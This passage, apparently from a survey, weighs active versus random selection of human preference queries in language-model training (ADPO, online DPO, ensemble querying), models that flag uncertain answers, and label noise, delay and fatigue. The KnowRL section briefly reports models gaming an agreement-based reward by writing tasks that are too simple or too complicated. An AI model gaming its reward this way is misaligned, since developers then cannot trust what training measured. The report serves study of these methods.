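Ji and colleagues adapted APPO into a practical method, ADPO, which uses the model's own probability instead of the confidence width. It requests a human choice between two responses if their predicted rewards differ by less than 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted preference between 18% and 82%. (The published formula reverses the inequality, but the paper's text and results fit this rule.) For all other pairs, ADPO trains on the model's own prediction as if a person had given it. Ji and colleagues note that their theory doesn't apply to ADPO.

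They tested it on about 62,000 pairs with existing labels and measured the average score on six standard tests:

| Training | Choices used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO on all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without the model's own predictions | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

ADPO scored higher than DPO with about half as many human choices. But DPO barely improved after the first 35,700 choices, so most of that reduction was possible without selection. When the learner trained only on the pairs it had selected, it did slightly worse than DPO with fewer choices. ADPO's advantage therefore seems to come from training on its own predictions, not from asking better questions. The advantage also depends on a single test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.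 On the other five tests, DPO trained on all pairs averaged 0.3 points higher.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, where the language model generates new responses throughout training. The active rule first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most unpredictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in predicted reward. ADPO, by contrast, selects pairs with a small difference. Other language models and reward models made all the choices between responses.

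A model trained on randomly selected pairs beat its starting version in 54.7% of comparisons judged by the language model GPT-5, while one trained on actively selected pairs did so in 49.0%, no better than without the training. Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and task that Oh and colleagues report, although many of the differences were small. Active selection also took 20 times as long per training cycle.

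Active selection was most useful in preventing collapses, in which a model becomes worse at everything except the task it is being trained on. On one task, with two of the judges, the small model Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on general tests after training on random pairs, and almost nothing after training on actively selected ones. But in another setting, active selection led to an average loss of 9 points and random selection led to none. The experiments tested only one active selection rule and only models with at most seven billion parameters.

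Asghari and colleagues report a much larger saving. With fewer than 20,000 choices between two responses, their trained model did as well as one trained by ordinary offline RLHF on 200,000. For each prompt, their language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs, and the system asks about the pair on which the 100 small networks disagree most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the system chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because a choice between the latter two would reveal almost nothing.

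Selection accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. The offline method collects all its choices before it starts to improve the language model, while the new one updates the model after every 64 choices. A version that updated just as often but showed random pairs also did much better than the offline method. A reward model made the choices in place of a human. The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues predict for a million choices is an extrapolation.

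Their system also asks one question about every prompt, choosing only which responses to show and never whether to ask. It can therefore partly choose its queries, as binary search does and a selective sampling learner cannot. The contrast with Oh and colleagues' results may come from this difference or from the separate ensemble, which measures missing data more directly than the model's own probability does. No experiment has yet compared the two rules under the same conditions.

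### Language models trained to say "I don't know"

A language model can learn to output "I don't know", but this doesn't make it a KWIK learner. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) presents knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. A three-billion-parameter language model first answers each training question five times, and another model checks the answers. The more often the first model was right, the more weight the question gets in training. If all five answers were wrong, the training example contains the correct answer followed by an "I don't know" marker, so the model learns to give an answer and flag it as doubtful.

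The published results imply these error rates on new questions:

| Test | Errors after ordinary training | Answers flagged | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 69% | 43% | 54% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 80% | 46% | 73% |
| SciQ (science) | 37% | 11% | 33% |

The flags are usually justified, since 92% of the flagged answers on HaluEval were wrong, but many wrong answers have no flag. An earlier method, R-Tuning, flagged 78% of its answers on HaluEval, including half of the correct ones. About a third of the answers it left unflagged were wrong.

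On SciQ, the easiest of the three tests, ten unflagged answers in a row would all be right only about 2% of the time, assuming independent errors. For a KWIK learner with δ = 5%, they would all be right at least 95% of the time. The number of flags also has no limit. A KWIK learner is given the right answer after it outputs ⊥, but the language model isn't given one after it flags a question, so it will keep flagging similar questions.

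The flags can also be misleading on unfamiliar kinds of questions. On SelfAware, a test that includes unanswerable questions, the model flagged 42% of its answers to answerable questions but only 16% of its answers to unanswerable ones. On two other tests, it flagged about two thirds of its answers to unanswerable questions and half of its answers to answerable ones.

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, train a model to judge which tasks it can do, without any human answers. The model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible and then judges each one eight times. Its reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. After 30 rounds, a measure of how consistently the model classified its own tasks had risen from 33.6% to 43.0% for one model and from 39.2% to 48.3% for another. (The paper's headline gain of 28% is the relative increase for the first model.)

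Kale and Dhami don't report how often the models answer wrongly or refuse to answer. The reward also depends on agreement, not accuracy, so a model that misjudges a task the same way eight times gets the full reward. During training, the models began to write tasks that were too simple or too complicated because these produced more agreement, so Kale and Dhami had to filter them out.

### When the human's answers are wrong or slow

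No person answered questions while the learner was running in any of the three preference-training experiments. Real people make more mistakes on some questions than on others, and a learner that asks about difficult cases will receive more wrong answers than one that asks at random. These mistakes violate CAL's assumption that answers are error-free, and they can violate the linear rules' assumption that the average answer is a linear function of the features.

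*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) studied this problem on small datasets, with simulated errors that were more common in difficult cases. It recommends comparing any query rule with random selection at every budget. When answers to difficult cases may be unreliable, it suggests asking about those cases several times, passing them to an expert or using a rule that allows for noise.

Asking the same question several times is least effective when people are often wrong, which is when it is most needed. If people are right 90% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right 97% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, for three times the work. Repetition doesn't help at all if everyone makes the same mistake. Oh and colleagues saw an automated judge make this kind of consistent error. During one run, a model's responses shrank from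 an average of 206 characters to nothing, and the judge still preferred them to the original model's responses in more than 70% of comparisons.

Query counts also don't reflect how long each question takes to answer. The slowest comparisons for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took 30 times as long as the fastest. Suppose a random comparison takes one minute and a selected one takes two, because the responses differ in subtle ways. The 32,000 choices for ADPO would then take 1,067 hours, compared with 1,033 hours for all 62,000 pairs. A designer who wants to save human time should therefore measure labelling time as well as the number of queries.

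Delay breaks the assumption that each answer arrives before the next input. In the running example with a cut of 700, CAL would make about eight queries in the first 64 rounds if each answer came immediately. If the answers came in batches of 64, it would have to ask about every distinct score in the first batch, about 62 queries. Rules based only on the confidence width avoid this problem because the width depends on which inputs the learner has asked about, not the answers. The learner can update the width as soon as it sends a question, although its predictions will lag behind.

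Fatigue breaks another assumption, that a person's chance of answering correctly doesn't depend on how many questions they have already answered. Selective querying could make fatigue worse by removing the easy questions and leaving a long series of hard ones. If a person's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% over a day, the gap between right and wrong answers would shrink from 90 to 70 percentage points. The learner would then need about 65% more answers for the same precision, which would tire the person further. Repeating a few earlier questions would reveal the decline but use extra queries.

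With several teachers, a single function may no longer describe all the answers. In 2012, Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan proposed estimating a separate linear function for each teacher. They treat a teacher as an expert on an input if that teacher's margin is close to the largest. The learner predicts with the average of these experts. If a lawyer's estimated margin on a contract is 0.8 and an engineer's is 0.1, the learner follows the lawyer. One version of the algorithm asks all the teachers or none, while another asks only those who might be experts on the input.

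The margin measures how consistently a teacher answers, not how accurately. A teacher who always makes the same mistake looks like an expert, and the learner can detect this only by asking questions whose answers it has from another source.
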